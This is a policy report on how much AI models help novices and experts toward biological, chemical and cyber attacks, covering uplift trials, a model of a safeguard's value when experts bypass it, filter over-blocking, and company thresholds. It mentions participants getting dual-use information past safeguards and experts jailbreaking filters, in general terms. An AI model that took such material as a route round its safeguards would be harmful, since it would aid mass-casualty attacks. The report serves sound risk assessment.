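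Part of the reason may be that models have poor judgement about what to do next. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave AI agents the records of real laboratory projects up to a point where the scientists had to make a decision, and asked for the next step. Across 20 such tasks, the best two agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each met about 41% of the criteria, which were based on what the laboratory had decided. The agents may be a little better than this score suggests, because a laboratory's decision isn't always the only good one. They were good at interpreting earlier experiments, and one-sentence hints showed that they often had the knowledge they needed. An expert could give such a hint, but a novice usually couldn't.

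OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* warns that existing tests use charts and images selected for scientific papers, so they may miss the failed experiments and unclear images that scientists deal with every day. A model's score on those tests may therefore overstate how much it would help someone whose experiment has gone wrong.

### Work on a computer

In 2024, RAND and OpenAI published studies in which people planned biological attacks on paper with and without the models of the time, and neither found a statistically significant advantage.

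More recent results on computer-based biology are very different. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult problems from eight biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The researchers had results from experts without AI for four of the tests, and the novices with AI did better than the experts on three of them.

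*Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary on the study, reports that the ratio comes from accuracies of about 5% without AI and 17% with it, so novices with AI still got roughly five in six answers wrong. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. Only ten people answered the written and multiple-choice questions, which made up six of the eight tests, though each person answered many questions both with and without AI.

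The models alone often scored higher than novices using them, so the novices were evidently not getting everything the models could offer. Better training or easier tools could therefore increase uplift without a new model. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting dual-use information despite the safeguards.

This study and the Active Site trial used models of the same generation, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. With AI, novices became about four times as accurate on a computer and perhaps 1.4 times as successful in a laboratory. The ratios measure different things, but the difference is large enough to suggest that results on a computer are a poor guide to results in a laboratory.

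In cybersecurity the gap between planning and doing should be much smaller, because the whole job takes place on a computer. A model working as an agent can run the tools, read the error messages and try again, so the user has much less to do. The June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 says Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, was the most capable model Anthropic had evaluated on cyber tasks. It scored far higher than Opus 4.8 on skills such as developing exploits.

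Those scores measure the model's ability, not uplift, because they include no control group of people working without the model. For a novice, the two may still be close. If a novice could do almost none of a task and the model can do all of it, nearly everything the model does is uplift. A professional hacker might have done the same work more slowly without the model, so the professional's uplift would mostly be the time saved.

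### Do experts gain less?

An expert already knows much of what a model can explain, so may gain less from it than a novice, but also starts much closer to success. Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, modelled a biological attack as a chain of steps that all have to succeed. In their model, a successful attacker is likely to be highly capable, even though less capable people are far more numerous. Shorter chains reduce the advantage of being highly capable, and less capable people can then become the more likely source of a successful attack.

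Suppose, for illustration, that an attack has ten steps, and that a novice has a 50% chance of completing each one while an expert has a 90% chance. The novice completes all ten about 0.1% of the time and the expert about 35% of the time. If AI raises the novice's chance at each step to 60% and the expert's to 95%, the novice's overall chance rises about sixfold, to 0.6%, while the expert's less than doubles, to 60%. But the expert gains 25 percentage points and the novice only half a point. Helping novices would add more successful attacks than helping experts only if more than about fifty novices made an attempt for every expert who did.

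Real steps aren't independent or equally hard, so the figure of fifty is only illustrative. But the example shows that the ratio measured in a trial can be larger for novices even when most of the added risk comes from experts.

It isn't clear that experts gain less. In chemistry tests of Mythos 5, Anthropic found that the model helped more when its user had more expertise. Tests of the next version, Mythos 5.1, suggest a reason. Anthropic observed that people who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors forward. Something similar probably happened in the Active Site trial, where an experienced biologist would have been more likely to notice that a model had recommended the wrong DNA. As models make fewer mistakes, the ability to catch them will matter less, and novices may benefit most.

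### The evidence on experts

Few trials have tested experts. METR explains that experts are harder to recruit than novices, that success is harder to define when the work is new, and that dual-use research needs closer oversight. Even the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and four new leading models came out while it was running. Companies often have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, so their tests on experts are small, and the participants write plans instead of carrying them out.

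One such trial tested Claude Mythos Preview, released two months before Mythos 5. Biologists with doctorates wrote plans for a virology task, and those without a model had the lowest average score. *Section 2*, a digest of that model's safety tests, reports that plans written with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for plans written with the older Opus 4.6. That is a sizeable improvement between models from the same year, but a plan with four critical failures would still need a lot of repair.

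To test Mythos 5, Anthropic asked ten chemists with doctorates to work on a novel chemical threat, seven with the model and three with only the internet. The control group was so small that one unusually good or bad chemist could change the result. In a biological exercise, five teams, each with a biologist, an operational expert and a skilled AI user, reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, but experts found critical gaps in every team's plan.

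Anthropic's strongest evidence came from a defensive exercise. Six biologists, each working with an AI expert, had 16 hours to design a way to protect rice from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Two of the three non-specialist teams outscored every specialist team. The graders estimated that the plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, but no team worked without it to test that estimate.

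Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 and five biologists. This time the specialist teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell their work from the others'. Seven of nine participants said they could not have completed the task without the model. The two exercises suggest that a good biologist with one of these models can make up for much of the specialist knowledge they lack, at least on paper.

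Based on evidence like this, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell just short of CB-2, the level at which a model could replace the rare expertise needed for novel weapons, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. It also concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced actors. That is plausible, because a strong team could partly make up for the model's main weaknesses, which were a lack of original ideas and a tendency to continue with plans in which it had already found flaws.

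The evidence is still thin for such an important judgement. In a review of Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.1, MCNAIR objects that the human tests may have involved fewer than ten experts, with only three for chemistry. Two of those three rated the model as about equal to a knowledgeable specialist, and the third gave it zero out of four. Anthropic also couldn't check in a laboratory whether Mythos 5's biological designs would work.

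### Results by population and model date

| Study | Population and task | Date of models | Effect | Have newer models overtaken the result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND and OpenAI | People with varied expertise, planning on paper | 2023 | No statistically significant advantage | Yes |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices in a laboratory | Mid-2025 | Success rate on a typical task 1.42 times as high (0.74 to 2.62); no significant difference in the main outcome | Probably, since 2026 models give better advice |
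| Rodriguez and colleagues | The 77 AI users in the same trial | Mid-2025 | 31 people used a DNA assembly plan that couldn't work; 12 of the 29 with a workable plan succeeded | Yes, for several of the models' mistakes |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices on a computer | Mid-2025 | 4.16 times as accurate (2.63 to 6.87) | Probably, since the models themselves have improved |
| *Section 2* (Mythos Preview) | Biologists with doctorates, planning on paper | April 2026 | 4.3 critical failures per plan, against 6.6 with Opus 4.6 | Probably, by Mythos 5 |
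| Anthropic (Mythos 5) | Six biologists paired with AI experts, planning on paper | June 2026 | Two of three non-specialist teams outscored every specialist team | No clear sign; Mythos 5.1 gave similar results |
| Anthropic (Mythos 5.1) | Five biologists paired with AI experts, planning on paper | September 2026 | Specialist teams scored slightly higher, but graders couldn't reliably tell the difference | Too recent to tell |

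## What is a safeguard worth if it stops only the unskilled?

A safeguard that experts can bypass may still prevent most of the harm a model would add, or very little of it. The amount depends on how many skilled and unskilled people would attempt an attack, how much the model would help each group, and how much damage each group would do.

### Working out the value

Suppose that one kind of attacker makes N attempts a year. Each attempt has a chance s₀ of succeeding with whatever help is available elsewhere, and a higher chance s₁ with the model's full help. Without a safeguard, the expected number of successful attacks is N × s₁. With one, a share q of the attackers get past it and keep the higher chance, while the others fall back to s₀. The safeguard therefore holds in a share 1 − q of attempts, and each time it holds, it lowers the chance of success by s₁ − s₀. If a successful attack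 causes a loss L, the safeguard prevents an expected yearly loss of

N × (1 − q) × (s₁ − s₀) × L

The safeguard's total value is the sum of this amount over every kind of attacker. In the following invented example, every successful attack does the same damage.

| | Novices | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year (N) | 100 | 2 |
| Chance of getting past the safeguard (q) | 5% | 80% |
| Chance of success without the model (s₀) | 0.01% | 1% |
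| Chance of success with the model (s₁) | 0.1% | 3% |
| Expected successes a year, no safeguard | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Expected successes a year, with the safeguard | 0.0145 | 0.052 |

The safeguard cuts the total by 58%, from 0.16 to 0.0665 attacks a year, or from about one every six years to about one every fifteen. Fewer attacks by novices account for 91% of the reduction. Experts are responsible for 78% of the attacks that remain, so someone who looked only at those attacks might wrongly conclude that the safeguard was useless.

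Different assumptions give very different answers. The next table counts one successful attack by a novice as a loss of 1.

| Change to the example | Expected loss without the safeguard | With it | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.0665 | 58% |
| A leaked bypass lets 90% of novices through | 0.16 | 0.143 | 11% |
| Another model already gives novices a 0.08% chance and experts 2.5% | 0.16 | 0.139 | 13% |
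| The five novices who get past are also the most able | 0.16 | 0.1115 | 30% |
| The unprotected model tempts twice as many novices to try | 0.26 | 0.0665 | 74% |
| An expert's attack does ten times the damage | 0.70 | 0.5345 | 24% |

The leaked bypass and the rival model reduce the safeguard's value most, so it matters a great deal whether novices can borrow a bypass or switch models. In the fourth row, five unusually able people account for half of the novices' expected successes, and the same five defeat the safeguard. This assumption is plausible because persistence helps both in carrying out an attack and in defeating the safeguard. The fifth row favours the safeguard because some people may attempt an attack only if they know that a model will help them.

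In the last row, the safeguard prevents more harm than in the original example, but a smaller share of the total, because most of the harm now comes from people it rarely stops. If an expert's attack did a hundred times the damage, the safeguard would reduce total harm by 15%.

The formula also treats every bypass as a complete failure of the safeguard, which is too harsh. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) proposes a more detailed model in which an attacker's chance of success depends on how much time they spend. If jailbreaking the AI takes longer than its help would save, the attacker gains nothing from it even though the jailbreak worked.

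### How many attackers are there, and how skilled are they?

Biological attacks are very rare. According to the Center for Security Policy Studies' *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Facilitating Access to Biological Threats*, the Global Terrorism Database lists 36 of them among 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years. The number of attempts is much harder to establish, because many failures never become public. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, counts about eight public incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years. Some of the specialists Righetti interviewed believed that more than ten people a year intend such an attack. An error that large in the number of attempts would change a safeguard's estimated value thirtyfold.

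Skilled groups have a surprisingly poor record with weapons of mass destruction. In CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal published at the US military academy at West Point, the terrorism analyst Peter Bergen describes Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult that recruited scientists and had hundreds of millions of dollars. Righetti cites an estimate that the cult spent about $60 million in today's money on such weapons. After several failed attempts at biological weapons, it turned to nerve gas, and its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway killed 13 people. Islamic State once ruled more people than live in New York City but produced only crude chemical weapons.

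Skill hasn't predicted the number of deaths among lone attackers either. The FBI held Bruce Ivins, one of the leading biological weapons researchers in the United States, solely responsible for the 2001 anthrax letters, which killed five people. Omar Mateen, who had no training from a terrorist group, shot and killed 49 people in Orlando in 2016. But these cases are weak evidence about epidemics, which no terrorist has managed to cause and which could kill far more people than any of these attacks.

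Bergen thinks that terrorists failed because the technical barriers were high, in which case a model that lowers them is dangerous. Ouagrham-Gormley's book on biological weapons programmes also attributes such failures to the way the work was organised. According to Eukaryote Writes Blog's summary of the book, the American, Soviet, Iraqi, South African and Aum programmes all yielded little of military use despite enormous spending, partly because secrecy forced managers to trust results they couldn't easily check. A chatbot can't solve that problem, although it might let an attacker manage with fewer staff. None of these programmes had anything like today's AI, so their failures don't show how much it would have helped.

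Many terrorists have had some technical education. Bergen and a colleague studied 79 people responsible for five major attacks between 1993 and 2005. More than half had attended university, and more than half of those had scientific or technical degrees. An engineer with no training in biology is a novice as far as a biological safeguard is concerned, but is used to following technical instructions and solving problems.

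Such people can also learn to use AI from one another. Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, a Nigerian militant group, and found that they had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives. Members of Islamic State had trained them in person. None of this involved weapons of mass destruction, but similar training could teach novices to bypass a safeguard even if no one published the method.

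### The case that novices are most of the benefit

Righetti has published a calculation much like the invented example, using estimates from case studies, interviews and surveys. It covers individuals and groups of up to five people who try to start an epidemic, and compares the risk without AI to the risk if AI enabled an extra 10% of science graduates to make an influenza virus in a laboratory and also helped them plan an attack. The table gives Righetti's central estimates, and the last two rows show their products.

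| | Laboratory biologists with PhDs | People with a science or engineering degree | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number with enough money to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus, without AI and with it | 20%, 40% | 1%, 11% | 0.1%, 1% |
| Of those, could also overcome the practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million, without AI and with it | 0.3, 0.3 | 0.03, 0.06 | 0.01, 0.02 |
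| Share of the risk without AI | 74% | 19% | 6% |
| Share of the risk that AI adds | 12% | 67% | 20% |

Without AI, PhD biologists account for most of the risk, even though they are fewer than one in fifty of the people who would try to cause an epidemic. But most of the risk that AI adds comes from everyone else, because there are so many more of them and their chances of success improve the most. Righetti estimates that AI would raise the yearly chance of an epidemic from 0.15% to 1.05%, and expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. On the same figures, a safeguard that stopped everyone except the PhD biologists would cut the total risk by about three-quarters.

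This is probably the best argument for safeguards that stop only novices. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reaches a similar conclusion with less arithmetic. It argues that bioterrorism has been rare mainly because of technological limits, and that many people and groups would want to cause a catastrophe if the means were widely available. It therefore favours measures that keep weapons from poorly resourced attackers, including better guardrails on AI.

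A safeguard that delays novices by several weeks could also end many of their attempts. Righetti estimates that, of the people willing to spend a month on such a project, only about a third would continue for three months and 8% for a year. But the few who persist matter most, because in Righetti's survey, people who would work for at least a year accounted for 63% of the science graduates' expected successes in the laboratory without AI. They are also the most likely to keep trying to get past a safeguard.

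Specialists seem to share some of this optimism about safeguards. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts on the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza, and fell back to 0.4% if governments and companies also took protective measures. Those measures combined safeguards against jailbreaks with a ban on open weights for leading models and mandatory screening of DNA orders, so the forecast doesn't isolate the effect of the safeguards.

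The main objection to the case for stopping novices is that it assumes a large uplift. In Righetti's scenario, eleven times as many science graduates succeed in the laboratory with AI as without it, a far larger uplift than the Active Site trial found. The estimates are also very uncertain. The 90% range for the yearly chance of an epidemic with AI runs from 0.15% to almost 13%. Righetti's outside reviewers gave a somewhat lower central estimate of 0.6%, but they had seen Righetti's numbers first.

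Righetti also assumes that an epidemic kills the same number of people whoever starts it, and leaves out states and larger groups. If experts would cause much deadlier epidemics than novices, they would account for more of the danger. In another of Righetti's scenarios, AI also helps attackers find more dangerous viruses, which raises expected deaths from 14,000 to 52,000 a year even though no more people can make a virus. If only experts could use that kind of help, a safeguard that stopped only novices would leave most of the danger in place.

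Biology may not be a good guide to other fields. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) modeled nine kinds of cyberattack using the same factors: attackers, attempts, success and damage. AI increased the estimated risk in seven of them, but it didn't consistently help either low-skill or high-skill attackers more.

### The case that it is mostly show

The opposing view is that safeguards stop people who would have failed anyway and miss the ones who could succeed. Mauroni makes the first half of this argument in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*. He imagines an angry loner with a high school education who gets full technical instructions from an AI without safeguards. He accepts that the AI could help with the middle stages of making a biological weapon, but thinks obtaining the right organism and spreading it would remain big obstacles.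 He also asks why such a person wouldn't just buy a rifle.

Mauroni believes that, for novices, N and s₁ − s₀ in the formula are both close to zero. The record gives him some support. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* finds that terrorists have historically preferred cheap, accessible and reliable technology to sophisticated innovations. Even in Righetti's scenario, people without a science degree contribute only a fifth of the risk that AI adds.

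But Mauroni's loner is the weakest attacker he could have chosen. The people who matter most in Righetti's calculation have science or engineering degrees, as many terrorists have had. Most would probably prefer a gun too, but an epidemic could kill millions, so even a very few exceptions could make the expected loss large. Mauroni's doubts also depend on how capable AI is. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) fairly described the research on AI and biological risk as "nascent, often speculative", but models have improved a great deal since then.

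In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, Hersman and Nelson (2026) object that AI safety work concentrates on a single "lone wolf virus terrorist" and neglects terrorist groups and states. Hersman used to run the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Nelson co-wrote the risk-chain model in which a successful attacker is likely to be highly capable. They also point out that the steps for making chemical weapons or explosives are quite different from those for making biological weapons, so a model's results on virology can't replace tests of those other dangers.

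Hersman and Nelson want broader safeguards, so their objection is compatible with thinking that the existing ones work against novices. Breaking Defense (2026) similarly argues that AI companies should treat AI-assisted conventional attacks about as seriously as chemical, biological and nuclear ones. If unskilled attackers mostly choose guns and bombs, as Mauroni expects, blocking help with explosives might prevent more attacks than blocking help with viruses, though each attack would do far less damage than an epidemic.

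The misuse that companies have reported fits the view that skilled people are the ones to worry about. The five biological cases in Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), involved researchers, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. But Anthropic chose its most notable and novel cases, as NTI points out, and a novice whom a classifier stops at the first question would hardly qualify. Since Anthropic caught these researchers, experts' q must depend on monitoring as well as on their skill at jailbreaking.

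Calling safeguards in general "mostly show" seems too strong. The description could be accurate for a particular safeguard if novices had no realistic chance of succeeding even with the model's full help, or could easily get the same help elsewhere.

### What the blocking costs

Claude Fable 5 shows how much a safeguard can restrict legitimate users. Anthropic launched it in June 2026 with a filter that blocked almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company expected many false positives and accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic. Waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

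The Next Web's *Access versus catastrophe* reports that users noticed harmless requests setting off the safeguards and some sessions stopping mid-task. On August 7 Anthropic introduced a narrower filter, which reduced the number of biology requests passed to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. Patients and students could then get answers about lab results, symptoms and basic biology, and doctors could get more help with clinical work. Fable 5 still didn't answer questions on virology, toxicology or molecular design, so it remained unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

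Anthropic says the new filter still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests. If so, most of what the old filter blocked was harmless, and blocking it prevented little misuse. But a percentage doesn't show how many people the filter still blocks, or whether the narrower version is easier to bypass.

False positives are hard to avoid when attackers are rare. Suppose that people send a model a million biology questions a day and ten of them are dangerous. A filter that catches all ten but also blocks 1% of the rest will block about a thousand harmless questions for every dangerous one. Reducing the number of harmless questions blocked by 85% would still leave about 150 for every dangerous one.

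Blocking a whole subject makes it harder for experts to disguise dangerous work as ordinary research. Anthropic worries that sophisticated attackers can do this, and it cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have active chemical or biological weapons programmes. A skilled biologist can pass off dangerous questions as ordinary virology if a filter allows the subject, but needs a jailbreak if the filter blocks all of it. Blocking all virology also stops honest virologists from using the model for their work. In the invented example, lowering the experts' chance of getting past from 80% to 40% would prevent another 0.016 attacks a year, a tenth of the original total. If an expert's attack did ten times as much damage as a novice's, this would prevent almost twice as much damage as the safeguard prevents by stopping novices.

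Whether that is a good trade depends on what the blocked researchers would have achieved. Righetti values the 12,000 deaths a year that AI adds in the first scenario at about $100 billion. If safeguards prevented a tenth of those deaths, the benefit would be worth about $10 billion a year, enough to justify refusing many homework questions. But blocking researchers could also cause deaths by delaying a vaccine or a drug, and those deaths would be much harder to trace to a filter. Giving verified researchers special access could reduce that harm without removing the safeguards for everyone.

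Safeguards can also create false confidence. Bergen cites tests by the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism in which 15 of 27 AI models gave information on weapons of mass destruction beyond what was publicly available. A third of the models gave what the testers called "real assistance" with making such a weapon or planning an attack. A government that assumed most models were as well protected as the best ones could easily neglect its other defences.

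A company might also release a more dangerous model because it trusts the safeguard. The formula compares a protected model with an unprotected one, but if the company would never have released the model unprotected, the right comparison is with no release. In the invented example, there would be 0.03 successful attacks a year without the model and 0.0665 with the protected model. The safeguard would prevent 58% of the attacks expected from an unprotected release, yet the release it made possible would more than double the number expected with no release. The release might still be worthwhile if its benefits outweighed the extra attacks.

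## How are uplift thresholds used in company policy and law?

The leading AI companies set capability thresholds to try to decide in advance how dangerous a model must be before it needs stronger safeguards. For chemical and biological weapons, a threshold usually specifies how much uplift a model would give a certain kind of person. Recent laws call for large developers to have such thresholds but mostly let the companies choose the wording.

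### From a definition to a safeguard

A company starts by naming an actor and a harm, such as a person with a science degree who wants to make a known biological weapon. It then decides how much help would be too much, compared with what that person could do without the model. It tests whether a new model gives that much help. If the model does, or the company can't rule it out, the company applies the safeguards its policy requires for that level.

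The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from an industry body of leading AI developers, compares this approach with the alternatives. A company could set a limit on the risk itself, such as the yearly chance of a disaster, but that chance is very hard to estimate. Righetti's range for the yearly chance of an epidemic with AI was so wide that a company couldn't check whether it had kept a promise to stay below 1%. A company could also limit the computing power it uses for training, which is easy to measure but a poor guide to danger. Capabilities are a compromise because companies can test them and they have at least some connection to harm.

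The table below gives definitions from three companies. Anthropic's come from the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8. OpenAI's come from its *Preparedness Framework*, as quoted by the Forum's brief, OpenAI and the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. Google DeepMind's are in the wording that the Forum recorded in May 2025. "ASL-3" is Anthropic's name for a set of protections that includes classifiers, red-teaming, bug bounties and security for the model's parameters.

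| Threshold | Actor | Baseline | Level of help | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | None stated (in 2025, online resources from 2023) | Significant help in making or obtaining, and using, weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Keep or improve the ASL-3 protections |
| Anthropic CB-2 | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | The best AI models of 2023 | Replaces the rare specialists needed to develop a novel weapon that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19 | Extend equally strong protections to more uses; advise governments on the likeliest threats |
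| OpenAI High, biological and chemical | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 | Meaningful help in creating known threats | No release until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk |
| OpenAI Critical, biological and chemical | An expert, or no human at all | None stated | An expert can develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or the model can complete the whole process itself using laboratory equipment | The same, plus safeguards during development |
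| OpenAI High, cyber | None named | None stated | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks by automating them, or by automating the discovery and use of software flaws | No release until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk |
| OpenAI Critical, cyber | None named | None stated | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or carries out novel attacks on such targets from a general goal | The same, plus safeguards during development |
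| Google DeepMind, weapons of mass destruction (May 2025) | An actor with few resources | None stated | Significant help with dual-use scientific protocols that substantially raises the ability to cause mass casualties | Further assessment or stronger safeguards |

### The actor determines what the safeguards must withstand

A company that names novices in its threshold will build safeguards to stop novices. Anthropic's policy shows this most clearly because it recommends a standard of protection for each threshold. At CB-1, a developer should make a strong argument that individuals and fairly small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Jailbreaks should be hard to use reliably and for long, and the developer should guard against opportunistic theft of the model's parameters. At CB-2, even well-resourced and well-staffed attackers should be unlikely to jailbreak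 the model reliably or to do catastrophic harm with a stolen copy. Anthropic expects this to require security at roughly the fourth level of RAND's five-level scale.

The actor a threshold focuses on also affects which attackers a company can leave out of its security requirements. In May 2025, Anthropic dropped the requirement that its ASL-3 security stop sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who wants to steal a model. It reasoned that the danger at that threshold comes from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak is more likely than a theft to cause this. The decision is a sensible use of a security budget if novices are the main worry, but it leaves a serious gap if the worry is a single expert team with a stolen model.

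A safeguard that professionals can bypass may still be working as its designers intended. Someone who complains that ASL-3 protections don't stop a state is objecting to the threshold, rather than to how well the protections meet it.

Moving up to CB-2 wouldn't necessarily fix this. Anthropic recommends the demanding standard for well-resourced attackers to the whole industry, but says it can't commit to it alone. At CB-2, it plans to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more uses of the model. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original 2023 policy committed the company to pause if adequate protections weren't ready. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. That argument has some force, since a rival's unprotected model can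 undo the benefit of a pause. But under the new policy, an announcement that a model had reached CB-2 wouldn't guarantee that its safeguards could resist experts.

### Why most thresholds are about novices

By May 2025, six companies in the Forum (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) had nearly the same biological threshold, which a model reaches when it significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with other available resources. The brief found full agreement only on the need to measure uplift for low-skilled people. Several companies also had thresholds for experts, but these varied more.

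Microsoft's thresholds were the most finely graded. A model reached Medium if it gave some help to an expert with a known threat. It reached High if it gave meaningful uplift to an expert with a novel threat, or to a person of medium skill with a known one. It reached Critical if it helped an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or made a known threat much easier for a low-skilled person. Such a scale at least lets a company act on uplift to experts before it becomes extreme.

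The agreement on novices is defensible. Novices far outnumber experts, and in Righetti's calculation people without a biology PhD accounted for most of the risk that AI added. Novices are also easier to recruit for a trial. But the agreement doesn't settle how much uplift is too much. The companies call the threshold amount "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Frontier Model Forum admits that developers must judge for themselves what these words mean. It adds that information alone may not get a person past practical obstacles such as access to a laboratory. It therefore recommends using the threshold mainly to decide when to investigate further or add safeguards, which is less ambitious than predicting an attack.

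In June 2025, OpenAI's head of safety systems expected some successors of the o3 model to reach the High threshold, and the company was concerned about "novice uplift" (Fortune, 2025).

### Putting a number on "significant"

Anthropic tried to be more precise when it tested Claude Opus 4 in the spring of 2025. In a small trial, people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, some with the model and others with only the internet. Anthropic had decided that a fivefold uplift would mean a significant increase in risk. Plans written with only the internet scored 25% on average and those written with Opus 4 scored 63%, an uplift of about 2.5 times.

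Epoch AI was among the critics of the trial, and Anthropic's fivefold criterion was impossible to meet with that control group. A plan can't score more than 100%, which is only four times the control group's 25%. The test could still give useful evidence.

The result also looks different when expressed as odds. If the scores were chances of success, the odds would have gone from 3 to 1 against to about 1.7 to 1 in favour, a fivefold increase. Both measures are valid, so a company that intends to use a ratio needs to specify which one. It also needs to choose a task hard enough to keep the control group's score low, so that the ratio can be reached. Even then, a fivefold increase on a written plan might mean much less in a laboratory.

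Anthropic concluded that it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had reached the threshold as clearly as it had for earlier models, so it released the model with ASL-3 protections as a precaution. It did not rely on the 2.5 uplift figure.

### Amazon's exceedance method

In July 2026, researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights made a more thorough attempt to turn a threshold into a test. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) breaks down the wording common to company policies on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and sets a criterion for each part. Amazon's policy, for example, concerns expert-level, interactive instruction that gives a non-expert material uplift and lets them reliably produce and deploy a weapon.

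The researchers defined non-experts by a minimum and a maximum level of education in each field. In biology, participants needed at least one relevant university-level course but couldn't have finished a degree in the subject. The researchers also fixed the stages that a plan had to cover and considered only attacks meant to cause at least 100 casualties, except in the nuclear scenario, which ended with the transfer of stolen material. They invited more than 7,000 people, and 527 took part.

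One group wrote plans using only the internet, and another wrote them with a pre-release model. A third group wrote plans without the model and revised them with it the next day. Sixty-seven specialists, who didn't know which plans had involved the model, scored each plan's accuracy, completeness and likely success. The third group let the researchers separate the model's effect on creating a plan from its effect on improving one. They found that the two effects went in opposite directions in at least one field.

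To count as material, an improvement in any of these scores had to be statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons, and had to equal at least 10% of the scale. The rule required both conditions for creating plans and for revising them. The researchers declared that a model had crossed the overall threshold only if it also passed three further tests:

- Specialists rated the help as expert-level in at least 10% of the plans.
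- The model gave practical technical instructions in more than 70% of them.
- The estimated chance of success was higher than the historical success rate of real attempts.

| Field | Plans with expert-level help | Material uplift | Estimated success above historical rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No | For mass casualties only |
| Biological | 19% | No | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes | Yes |
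| Nuclear | 26% | No | No |

Only the radiological result crossed the whole threshold. Amazon then retrained the model, updated its content filters and repeated the test, and the model no longer crossed it. Thresholds are supposed to prompt this kind of fixing and retesting, and few companies have described the whole process so openly.

In the chemical uplift test, specialists rated most of the model's help as expert-level, yet the participants' plans weren't materially better than those written with a search engine. Grading only the model's answers would therefore have made it look more dangerous than the uplift test did.

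However, the method's strictness makes it easier for a model to stay below the threshold. Requiring a 10-point rise on a 100-point scale is almost useless when the chances are small. The specialists' lowest average estimate of the chance that a model-assisted biological plan would cause mass casualties was 2.6%. On those ratings, the model could have multiplied the chance tenfold without coming near a 10-point rise. A fixed number of points is hard to exceed when everyone does badly, while a ratio is hard to exceed when the control group does well, as with Opus 4. The biological plans could still have crossed the threshold on other scores, such as accuracy.

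Requiring significance for both creating and revising plans also makes missing a danger more likely, which Vaccaro and colleagues consider the worse mistake. A participant partway through a biology degree is less skilled than the science graduate in Anthropic's CB-1, so the same model could pass Amazon's test and fail Anthropic's without either company making an error. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the numbers will need adjusting as models improve. They also acknowledge that nobody carried out the plans, so the chances of success are only specialists' guesses.

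### Recent judgements on named models

Anthropic treats all its most capable models as CB-1, including Claude Opus 5 and the Mythos and Fable series, although it hasn't shown that novices could succeed. According to *Behold Mythos!*, the company found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could use Mythos 5 to make such weapons.

CB-2 has been harder to judge. In June 2026, Anthropic placed Mythos 5 just below it, with much less confidence than it had about earlier models. In September, it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty", and released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

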